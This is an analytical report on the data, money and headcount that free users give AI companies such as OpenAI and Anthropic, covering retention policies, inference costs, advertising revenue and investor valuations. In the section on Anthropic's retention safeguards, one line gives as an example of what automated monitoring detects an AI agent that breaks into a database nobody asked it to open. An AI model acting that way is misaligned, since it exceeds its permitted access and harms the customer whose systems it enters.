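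Leaving a service doesn't by itself stop the company from training on a user's old chats. If someone stops using Claude with the training setting on, Anthropic can still use their chats for future training for as long as it keeps them. Someone quitting in protest may want to turn training off and delete their chats first.

### Business plans and zero data retention

Business and developer plans include a contractual promise not to train on customers' data. Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. It still stores the text, however. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. Business versions of the Claude app, like personal accounts, keep conversations so that users can return to them.

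Zero data retention goes further, because the company stores neither prompts nor answers. Hospitals, banks and law firms want this because text the company doesn't hold can't leak from its servers, and a court can't order the company to hand it over. When the court in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs, the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention.

Zero data retention has always had exceptions. Anthropic says it may still keep inputs and outputs where the law requires it or to combat misuse, and that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. A record that a request scored high for danger can therefore remain after the request itself is gone. The arrangement covers only certain products, mainly the API and Claude Code for enterprises, and Anthropic has to approve each organisation, so a private individual can't simply opt in.

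#### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, for safety purposes. The rule affected only businesses with zero retention, a minority of its business customers. Individuals on personal plans saw no change because Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic let employees read a stored conversation only if the safety systems had flagged it for serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers could read it. Their software prevented them from copying or exporting anything, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. For customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, the text stayed with Amazon or Google.

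Many customers objected anyway, mostly for reasons unrelated to training. Some held legally privileged documents, confidential financial information or drug safety reports, which are subject to strict rules about who may see them. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models.

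On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would move the records into the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Eligible customers could return to zero retention until the system was ready. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), from the following weeks, kept the 30-day rule for zero-retention organisations that had not been notified they were eligible.

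People disagreed about whether this counted as zero retention. Anthropic said that it gave customers the same privacy. Before the official announcement, when Reuters had reported only that a change was coming, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that it would not, because a company that must keep a copy still has one, wherever it is stored. Each claim is right for some customers. A bank that worries about what Anthropic could do with its text is about as safe as before June, but a law firm that wants no record to exist anywhere is less safe, because an opponent in court could demand the copy from the firm itself.

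The system went into public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported the change on the 23rd. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go into storage that the customer controls. Once they are there, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
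2. Automated systems search the records for patterns across many requests, such as an AI agent that breaks into a database nobody asked it to open.
3. If the systems find something, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor answers.
4. The customer's own security staff collect the report and investigate. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

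The customer pays for the storage. As of late November, the system worked with Anthropic's own platform and with Amazon's and Google's clouds, and support for Microsoft's was planned. Anthropic was sending instructions to eligible organisations, so a business can't yet assume it qualifies.

Anthropic did not train Claude on these customers' text before June, during the summer or after November. Under the new system, it will not train its safety classifiers on the records either, a use that personal accounts can't refuse. The June reports that Anthropic was "keeping everyone's data" were about retention, so people who concluded that it wanted the data for its next model were mistaken.

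The episode does show that Anthropic will give up custody of records to win customers. One professional services firm said the new safeguards let it use AI in parts of its business where it couldn't before, so Anthropic could now compete for spending there. Anthropic wasn't giving up training data, so the episode doesn't show how much that data is worth to it.

### Paying with money instead of text

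Someone who moves from free ChatGPT to a business account similarly stops providing text for training and starts paying. The heavy user mentioned earlier, who bought two business seats for $50 a month to get better privacy promises, pays OpenAI $600 a year. That may be worthwhile for privacy, because a contract is harder to change than a setting. But it makes little sense as a way to avoid helping OpenAI in the AI race, since a free account already has a setting that keeps ordinary chats out of training, and OpenAI can spend the $600 on computing power.

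AI companies have sometimes accepted data from developers where they would otherwise charge money. In 2025, Google's terms in most of the world allowed it to use text from the free version of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not text from the paid version. That year, OpenAI also gave some developers a daily allowance of free use if they agreed to share their API traffic for training.

With both the switch and the contract, users have to trust the company to keep its promises. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that a particular chat stayed out of a training set. There are still reasons to believe the promises. A lab that broke them would risk action by regulators for deceiving consumers. It would also risk losing its business customers, who provide much of its revenue and would have good reason to sue. A company is more likely to use the exceptions in its terms, or to revise the terms,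 than to break them outright.

A training opt-out doesn't affect the other channels, but the type of account can. A business seat adds a paying customer to the user count. A developer who uses the API may not be counted among the app's weekly users but still adds to revenue. The choice of product matters for advertising, since Claude has no ads, as Anthropic confirmed in its July 2026 policy update.

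| What the user gives | Free use, default settings | Free use, training off | Business or developer plan | Not using the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Given | Stopped for future training, except rated or flagged chats | Stopped by default; the customer can choose to share, and some free developer tiers train | Nothing new; stored chats stay available unless the user has opted out or deleted them |
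| Feedback | Given | Stopped only if the user doesn't rate answers | Depends on the contract and on what the customer sends | Stopped |
| Usage statistics | Given | Given | Given, and needed for billing | Stopped |
| Headcount | Given | Given | Given by business seats, as paying users; often not by API use | Stopped after a week |
| Attention to advertising | Given, if the product has advertising | Given, if the product has advertising | Normally stopped, and replaced by payment | Stopped |

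## What a free user costs and earns the company

Some free users say they lose the company money. Whether they do depends on how much each reply costs, how much the company earns from advertising, and how many free users eventually subscribe.

### The bill for 2025

The best estimate of what free users cost OpenAI comes from *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. It starts from press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion in 2025 on inference (running a finished model to answer people), including about $4.5 billion for paying users. That leaves about $4 billion for everyone else.

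*An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, gives a lower but less reliable figure of $2.9 billion. Rolfes says it covers 910 million people who pay nothing, citing The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. But that article gives 910 million as the number of all weekly users, including subscribers, and gives no separate cost for free users.

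OpenAI doesn't publish the cost either, and its profit margin varies widely depending on whether that cost is included. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* reports that the company's internal "compute margin" was about 70% in October 2025. This is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users, so it leaves out free users. Sevilla and colleagues count inference for all users and put the margin for the year at about 33%.

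Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, including revenue of $13.07 billion and a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* concludes that OpenAI earns far more from ChatGPT than it spends on serving it, free users included. But this assumes that OpenAI counted the cost of inference for free users in that $7.5 billion.

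OpenAI may have recorded much of the cost of free users under sales and marketing instead of cost of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues had already suspected this from earlier reports, since the free product is OpenAI's main way to advertise. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, and $4 billion for free users would explain most of the increase. The cost of revenue also leaves little room for free users, because inference for paying users ($4.5 billion) and the 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft ($2.6 billion) already come to $7.1 billion.

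One detail in the accounts counts against this reading. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing, but its charges under sales and marketing came to only $527 million, compared with $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If the reading is right, other cloud companies must have served most of the free users, which is possible but a little odd.

Obsolete's conclusion holds even if the $7.5 billion leaves out free users entirely. Adding $4 billion for them gives $11.5 billion, which is still less than revenue, so paying customers covered the cost of serving everyone. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion mainly because it also spent $19.18 billion on research and development.

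### One user's year

ChatGPT grew from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to around 900 million by the end of the year, so it had perhaps 600 million free users on average. Dividing $4 billion among them gives about $6.70 each.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI reported about 2.5 billion messages a day from some 700 million weekly users, or between three and four a day per user. Subscribers probably write more than average, so three a day is a reasonable guess for a free user. That makes 1,095 replies a year, each costing about 0.6 cents.

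The cost per reply may have fallen since then. In mid-2026, The Information reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to cut the cost of inference by more than half. When they applied it to visitors without an account, OpenAI at one point needed only a couple of hundred graphics processors to serve them all. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* cautions that guests can use very few features, so the saving may not carry over to the full product. Newer models may also do more computing before they answer, which would raise the cost.

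| Case | Assumptions | Cost per reply | Replies per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The saving applies to all free users; one message a day | 0.3 cents | 365 | $1.10 |
| Middle | Costs as in 2025; three messages a day | 0.6 cents | 1,095 | $6.57 |
| High | Replies cost twice as much as in 2025; ten messages a day | 1.2 cents | 3,650 | $43.80 |

These are average costs, and one person's questions may add less than the average. OpenAI pays for computing capacity in bulk, so its bill stays the same when one person decides not to ask a question. It saves money only when enough people leave that it can rent fewer chips or use the ones it has for something else.

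OpenAI also limits how much a free user can cost by switching heavy users to a cheaper model. In June 2026, free users could send the default model 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a weaker one, according to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026).

### What advertising brings in

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". He had also described ads as a last resort (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free tier and the $8 plan (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). The first ads appeared on 9 February.

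OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. The figures below are annualised, meaning OpenAI scales its recent income from ads up to a full year.

| Date in 2026 | Annualised advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| Late March | $100 million |
| End of August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday shopping season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

The August figure is from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The last two are from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which reports remarks by OpenAI's chief financial officer. Advertisers spend heavily around Cyber Monday, so $2 billion is probably a better guide to an ordinary month. Some advertisers may also still be experimenting. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies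 complained that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads.

OpenAI projected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. Because the growth came late in the year, revenue is likely to be closer to $1 billion.

Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year comes to $1.80 for each of about 1.1 billion free users, and $3 billion comes to $2.70. If each user sends three messages a day, that is between 0.17 and 0.25 cents per reply. This covers less than half of what the average reply cost in 2025, but most of it if OpenAI has in fact halved the cost for all users.

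Advertising income also varies by user. OpenAI opened its self-service system to advertisers in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa only at the end of August, so American users probably bring in far more than the average. OpenAI has also promised to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, so someone who asks ChatGPT to compare running shoes brings in more than someone who talks to it every night about their divorce.

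### Free users who later pay

OpenAI doesn't publish the share of free users who go on to subscribe. The closest substitute is the share of ChatGPT users who pay at any one time, about one in twelve. That share includes staff whose employers bought the subscription and who may never have used the free version. It leaves out people who subscribed and then cancelled, and Rolfes estimates that 41% of subscribers leave within a year.

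The share of OpenAI's users who pay has risen since early 2026, when the company was struggling to turn free users into paying ones, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026*.

Even a low conversion rate can cover the cost of many free users. A year of Plus costs $240. If OpenAI keeps 70% of that after paying for inference, as it did for paying users in October 2025, it has $168 left. In the middle case above, a free user costs about $4.40 more than they bring in from advertising. One new Plus subscriber who stays for a year therefore covers the net cost of about 38 free users.

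At the same 70% margin, a year of the $8 plan leaves OpenAI about $67, enough to cover the cost of only 15 free users, although these subscribers also see ads. The Information reported that at the start of 2026 OpenAI expected the $8 plan to reach 112 million subscribers and Plus to shrink by 80%, to about 9 million. OpenAI hoped that showing ads to more people would earn it more than Plus had.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gives a less commercial reason for the free tier. He told NPR that OpenAI's mission is to make the technology benefit everyone, partly by "making sure people can access it for free". According to Turley, OpenAI introduced subscriptions to keep the site usable when demand exceeded its computing power, and the revenue was a pleasant side effect.

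Turley also thinks OpenAI could quadruple its number of paying users, though they will always be a minority. Many of those new subscribers would come from the free tier, where the limits encourage people to upgrade. One woman who now pays for both ChatGPT and Claude described running out of free messages in the middle of a task. Heavy free users cost the most to serve, but they reach the limits most often, so they are probably the most likely to subscribe.

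### The prices companies put on data

A free user's text is also worth something to the company. Some developers get free use in return for sharing their data, and the amount they get gives a rough idea of the text's value.

In 2025, OpenAI gave free tokens to developers who shared their traffic with it and had already spent enough on its services. They could use up to a million tokens a day on larger models such as GPT-4o, and up to ten million on smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o normally cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents and 60 cents. On these two models, OpenAI therefore gave up at most $10 per million tokens shared, and often far less.

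If a question and its reply come to 500 tokens, someone who sends three messages a day produces about 550,000 tokens a year. That text would be worth $1.40 to $5.50 at GPT-4o's prices, and 8 to 33 cents at GPT-4o mini's.

The method is flawed because the implied price follows the price of the free answers rather than the value of the text, which is why the range is so wide. A developer's question doesn't become 17 times more useful to OpenAI because it went to the more expensive model. The method also overstates what OpenAI gave up, because list prices include a profit and some developers would never have paid for those tokens. OpenAI was also buying more than data, because a developer who builds a product on GPT-4o may become a paying customer for years.

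In 2025, Google offered its free developer tier in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, even though it couldn't use text from users there under its terms. Either Google thought these developers were worth attracting without their data, or it didn't think the missing data was valuable enough to justify charging them.

Growth was an even clearer motive in India. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving new users there a free year of its cheap plan, ChatGPT Go, mostly to win customers in a very large market. It didn't need to give away subscriptions to get text, because it could already train on free accounts. The text would also have been expensive. The plan normally costs around $5 a month, so OpenAI would have been paying $60 for perhaps 550,000 tokens, or about $110 per million, more than ten times the highest price in its developer scheme. Subscribers might write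 four times as much as ordinary free users, which would lower the price to about $27 per million.

### When a free user is a loss

The pieces fit into a simple formula for what a free user is worth to the company over a year:

net value = n × (a − c) + p × m + d

Here n is the number of replies, a is the advertising income per reply and c is the cost per reply. p is the chance that the person subscribes, m is what the company would keep from the subscription, and d is the value of their data. The formula leaves out whatever a larger user count is worth to investors.

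Heavy use by free users increases the company's loss only while a reply costs more than it earns. If advertising income per reply rises above the cost, a person who asks ChatGPT fifty questions a day to hurt OpenAI financially will be making it money. The average reply still costs more than it earns, but replies to some Americans who use ChatGPT for shopping may already earn more than they cost.

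Turning training off removes most of d but doesn't change the rest of the formula. At three messages a day, someone who has opted out and would never subscribe costs OpenAI about $4.40 a year after subtracting ad revenue, at 2025 costs, or about $1.10 if inference now costs half as much. A free Claude user with the same habits is more clearly a loss to Anthropic because Claude has no ads.

Across 1.1 billion free users, those two figures come to between $1 billion and $5 billion a year before counting new subscriptions. By comparison, OpenAI forecast in February that it would spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. It now expects to spend $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in, and still has $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI is therefore unlikely to cancel a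 training run because of what it spends on free users.

Computing power is a more plausible constraint than money. In 2025, demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded OpenAI's expectations, and the company had to buy expensive extra capacity at short notice, The Decoder reported. When chips are that scarce, those used to serve free users may not be available to researchers. But OpenAI decides how many free messages to allow and which model answers them, so it could tighten the limits at any time to free up chips. It accepts the loss on the free tier because it expects to gain more from it later.

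One person can't do much to turn that investment into a loss. If a million people each cost OpenAI $44 a year, as in the high case, and brought in nothing, they would add $44 million to its annual costs, an amount of cash the company currently goes through in less than nine hours.

Free use could begin to slow research if OpenAI found it much harder to raise money. Even if that happened, OpenAI could cut back the free tier before it cut research. Forlini reports that the company is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Turley expects some version of today's ChatGPT to stay free, but makes no such promise about its successor, an assistant that may be too expensive to give away.

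## How user counts and market share move investors and rivals

Someone who uses ChatGPT for free and has turned training off still counts as one of its 1.2 billion weekly users. Some critics think the count itself helps OpenAI build stronger models. They reason that more users give OpenAI a better story to tell investors, which lets it raise capital more cheaply and buy the computing power to make its models stronger.

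OpenAI describes its own business in similar terms. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), calls it a "flywheel", in which each turn makes the next one easier. Computing power leads to better models, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power. When OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round in March, it repeated the idea and added that its consumer audience is the "front door" to business customers, because people who use ChatGPT at home come to want it at work.

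In OpenAI's account, revenue from users pays for computing power. Critics argue that investors reward the company for having users even before those users have paid anything. Free users who never subscribe matter mainly if the critics are right.

### User numbers in OpenAI's fundraising

OpenAI behaves as if investors care about user numbers. The first sentence of OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), which announced a $40 billion round, mentions the 500 million people who use ChatGPT every week. Sam Altman's statement about the round also began with the number of users, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, OpenAI said it had been the fastest technology platform to reach 10 million users and then 100 million, and would soon be the fastest to reach a billion.

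The table compares those two rounds with the one OpenAI is now trying to complete. The first two valuations are "post-money", meaning they include the cash investors had just put in.

| Round | Valuation | Weekly users | Valuation per user | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $300 billion | 500 million | $600 | $6 billion (2024) | 50 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 900 million | $947 | $24 billion | 36 |
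| December 2026 (sought) | $1.25 trillion | 1.2 billion | $1,042 | $50 billion | 25 |

Between the first round and the third, weekly users grew 2.4 times, the valuation about 4 times and revenue about 8 times. Investors therefore paid more per user and less per dollar of revenue in the third round. The fall in price per dollar of revenue is normal for a young company, since early investors pay for growth that hasn't happened yet. User numbers may have helped to persuade them that it would happen, but three rounds are too few to tell.

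Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in its March 2026 round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Amazon and Nvidia had a particular reason to invest because they sell OpenAI computing power, so they benefit when people use ChatGPT heavily, whether or not those people pay.

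Financial analysts look at user numbers. When PitchBook (2026) assessed how well OpenAI can hold off competitors, it counted 905 million weekly users as a strength, but weighed that against the fall in ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services, from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year.

### What visitor numbers explained around 2000

Internet companies around 2000 are a better test, because dozens were publicly traded, most were losing money, and independent firms measured their visitors. In *The Eyeballs Have It* (1999), Brett Trueman, Franco Wong and Xiao-Jun Zhang found that companies with more visitors tended to have higher market values. Shiva Rajgopal, Suresh Kotha and Mohan Venkatachalam found the same among 86 companies. They also calculated that traffic accounted for 77% of the price in a sample of internet companies sold in 1999, according to the University of Washington (2000). One of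 these, the greetings-card site Bluemountainarts.com, had 9.2 million monthly visitors and almost no revenue. It sold for $780 million, or about $85 per visitor.

Rajgopal and his co-authors suspected that investors were paying for network effects, which make a site more useful to each visitor as others join and add ratings or content. A chatbot has much weaker network effects. The tenant in Glasgow doesn't get a better answer about rent because a neighbour also uses ChatGPT, except that the neighbour's chats might contribute slightly to training. Websites could also serve an extra visitor at almost no cost, while OpenAI pays for the computing behind every reply. Investors therefore have less reason to pay for OpenAI's free users than they had to pay for visitors in 1999.

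An index of internet shares fell by about 45% between February and May 2000. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, compared 84 companies before and after this crash, using three measures of traffic: how many people visited a site, how long they stayed, and how often they came back. They tested whether traffic explained a company's price-to-sales ratio, its market value divided by its revenue. In other words, they tested whether investors pay more for the same revenue when a company has a larger audience, which is close to the question about free users.

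The number of visitors and the time they spent on a site were both associated with higher price-to-sales ratios before and after the crash, in 1999 and in 2000, although some Wall Street analysts had declared such figures irrelevant. But monthly share returns were less closely related to visitor numbers in 2000 than in 1999. Before the crash, companies that spent more on marketing also had higher price-to-sales ratios, as if investors saw the spending as an investment. Afterwards, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. This matters for OpenAI because its free tier is partly a marketing expense.

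Demers and Lev used prices only up to May 2000, and internet shares kept falling for another two years. *Effects of Web Traffic Announcements on Firm Value* (Benbunan-Fich and Fich, 2004) covers 1996 to 2001 and measures how a company's value changed when it issued a press release about reaching a traffic milestone. From 1996 to 1999, the company's value rose by about 5% around the announcement. After that, such announcements had no positive effect.

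These results are compatible, because a popular site can be worth more than an unpopular one even when press releases about its popularity no longer impress investors. But the studies of market values rely on correlations, and popular sites may also have had better managers or products. Rajgopal warned at the time that market values would drop if companies couldn't eventually make money from their visitors. The online music shop CDNow had many visitors who rarely bought anything, and its shares had lost two-thirds of their value by April 2000.

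### Why $1,040 per user says little about one more

OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about $1,040 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. This is an average over everything OpenAI owns and sells, so it doesn't measure how much each ChatGPT user adds to the company's value. Business customers already brought in more than 40% of its revenue in March, and some of them use its models through the API without being counted as weekly users. The 1.1 billion users who don't subscribe bring in only advertising income.

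One more free user brings in between $1.80 and $2.70 a year in advertising income. If investors value that income at 25 times revenue, like the rest of the business, the user adds roughly $45 to $68 to the company's valuation. This estimate leaves out the chance that the user subscribes, but also the cost of answering their questions, which is currently higher than the advertising income.

A higher valuation also isn't money in the bank. OpenAI gets cash only for the shares it sells, so the effect of a user on a funding round is:

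extra cash = share of the company sold × increase in valuation

OpenAI is trying to sell about 1.6% of itself ($20 billion out of $1.25 trillion). If a free user added $68 to the valuation, OpenAI would raise about $1.09 more for the same stake. If the user added the full $1,040, it would raise less than $17 more. Investors negotiate over round numbers, so one more user almost certainly wouldn't change the deal.

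If 200 million users left an AI company within a few months, investors would probably expect less growth, and the company's valuation could fall by far more than 200 million times the value of one user.

### Revenue before users

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that weekly users were no longer the company's most important measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that Brockman called user counts "proxy metrics" that need a second step to turn into revenue. An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, and OpenAI plans to hold one in 2027. Employees should now judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which counts money expected later as worth less than money today:

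value today = future revenue / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the money arrives. Suppose a student uses ChatGPT for free and buys a $240 subscription in two years. At a discount rate of 20%, that subscription is worth $167 today. If one free user in twelve does the same, the average free user is worth about $14 by this measure. The discount rate and the conversion share are invented. OpenAI would probably use a high rate, though, since Brockman told staff to plan around six months, calling two years "an eternity in AI".

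The memo is good evidence of what OpenAI expects stock-market investors to ask about. The company still plans to increase its weekly users, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. But Brockman also wants to use more computing power to earn revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*. Free users compete with paying customers for that computing power.

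User numbers can also affect share prices. OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, but several listed companies depend on it. On 27 April 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets and its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026)). The next day, shares in SoftBank, which owned about 11% of OpenAI, fell 9.9%, according to Capital Brief. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 3.5% (Star-Telegram).

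Investors may have been reacting to more than the missed user target. The *Journal* had also reported Friar's worry that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly, which threatens a company like CoreWeave much more directly than a missed user target does. The Next Web concluded that the market cared about "whether the money works". The analyst Gene Munster accepted that the *Journal*'s story was true but thought investors were reading too much into it (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

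In December, the *Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, roughly 20% below target, while weekly users were at a record high. Forlini reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 12% the next day, more than three times as much as in April. Nvidia's fell 8%, but its chief executive had also just had a difficult hearing in the Senate, which may have affected other AI shares too. The April and December episodes differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but investors can evidently be alarmed even when user numbers aren't falling.

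### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which sells mostly to companies and developers, is the strongest evidence that a lab can raise enormous sums without a mass audience. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than OpenAI is asking for. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the amount raised at $81 billion and calls the IPO the biggest of all time, while *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) puts the amount at more than $100 billion. Anthropic had hoped to go public at $2 trillion, but its shares have since risen 45% above the offer price, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

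Before the sale, Anthropic had to describe its business to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports usage figures from the filing that are mostly about spending. Anthropic has 11,900 customers who spend more than $100,000, and users on its enterprise plan who don't write code average less than $75 a month. Anthropic also told investors that customers had adopted Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, faster than they had adopted its programming tool at the same stage. So it does use adoption as a selling point, but it emphasises adoption by people whose employers pay. Rijo found no mention of advertising in the filing.

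If investors paid a large premium for free users, they should value a dollar of OpenAI's revenue more highly than a dollar of Anthropic's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic's IPO valued it at about 22 times annual revenue, and its current share price values it at about 32 times. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of 25 times revenue and is having trouble finding buyers.

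That comparison doesn't show that investors value a company more for having free users, but it doesn't rule it out either. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, and it made an operating profit in the first half of the year, while OpenAI's growth has stalled and its losses are large. Investors might value OpenAI even less if it had the same finances and only 50 million users. OpenAI also depends on its users in a way Anthropic doesn't, because it hopes to sell them subscriptions and show them advertising.

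### Does money limit the leading labs?

Even if free users make capital a little cheaper, that speeds up research only when a shortage of capital is holding the lab back. At the rate OpenAI is using up cash this year, its cash would last almost three years. Mowshowitz reports that before its IPO, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Google can draw on the profits of its parent company, Alphabet. None of the three is likely to postpone its next training run for lack of cash.

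Both labs need more money from customers or investors to meet their future computing commitments. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's current revenue, and Oracle is only one of its suppliers. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Even if all the money from the IPO had gone to Anthropic and none to selling shareholders, its cash would cover only about a quarter of that.

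OpenAI's current funding round shows that an AI company can't always raise as much as it wants. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, so it lowered the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time. It had secured about $11 billion by early December. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that no wealthy clients were interested.

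As investors became less interested, OpenAI cut the amount it sought by a third, or $10 billion, but cut its valuation by only about a tenth. This counts against the defence of free use that OpenAI can always raise what it needs by selling a slightly larger stake. The lower valuation hardly matters for research, and the $10 billion reduction matters more, although OpenAI uses up that much cash in less than three months.

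User numbers had grown by about a third since February, so they don't seem to have caused the trouble. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) lists as causes the valuation, doubts about OpenAI's ability to raise cash, and the disappointing price of Anthropic's IPO. An extra 300 million weekly users, most of them free, didn't reassure investors enough to fill the round. The shortage of capital therefore limits how fast OpenAI can expand over the next few years, and free users seem to do little to relieve it.

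### From money to stronger models

Friar published figures on the link between money and computing power. OpenAI measures its computing capacity by the electrical power its data centres can draw, in gigawatts.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

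Friar argues that more computing power in these years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. The figures are equally consistent with the reverse, that growing revenue let OpenAI afford more computing power. They link computing power to revenue but don't cover free users separately.

Much of the new capacity will be used to answer users and customers. The agreement with Nvidia that OpenAI announced in February provides 3 gigawatts for this and 2 gigawatts for training models. If a user helped OpenAI raise an extra dollar, and OpenAI spent it in the same proportions, 40 cents would go towards training.

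A lead in computing power doesn't guarantee a lead in models either. In the spring, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it had secured more computing power than Anthropic (Tech Brew's *OpenAI can’t solve this equation* (2026)). Anthropic nevertheless overtook it in revenue in the second quarter, and several early testers disliked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. That doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak, and one of those testers was very impressed by its ability to operate a computer. Both companies need vast amounts of computing power to compete at the frontier, but what researchers do with it also seems to matter a great deal.

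凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese account of the Brockman memo, suggests that research will be among the last things OpenAI cuts. Brockman told staff that the company's most sustained investment would be keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, and that he expected these models to be the main basis of its revenue for the next two years.

### Alarms at Google and OpenAI

User numbers can also affect the race directly, by alarming competitors. In December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google had already built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, though it hadn't released it to the general public, so the quality of OpenAI's model can't have been the only reason for alarm. ChatGPT had gained a million users in five days by answering the kinds of questions that people usually typed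 into Google, which makes most of its money from search advertising.

Public enthusiasm probably did contribute to that alarm. But Google learned from those first million users that ordinary people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, and another million today wouldn't give it comparable new information.

In December 2025, OpenAI's Altman declared a "code red", which lasted eight weeks, and told employees to focus on the company's core products, according to Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Google had recently released Gemini 3, its most advanced model at the time, and Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that went viral. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 5.6% in December, the second monthly fall in a row, while visits to Gemini's rose by 28%.

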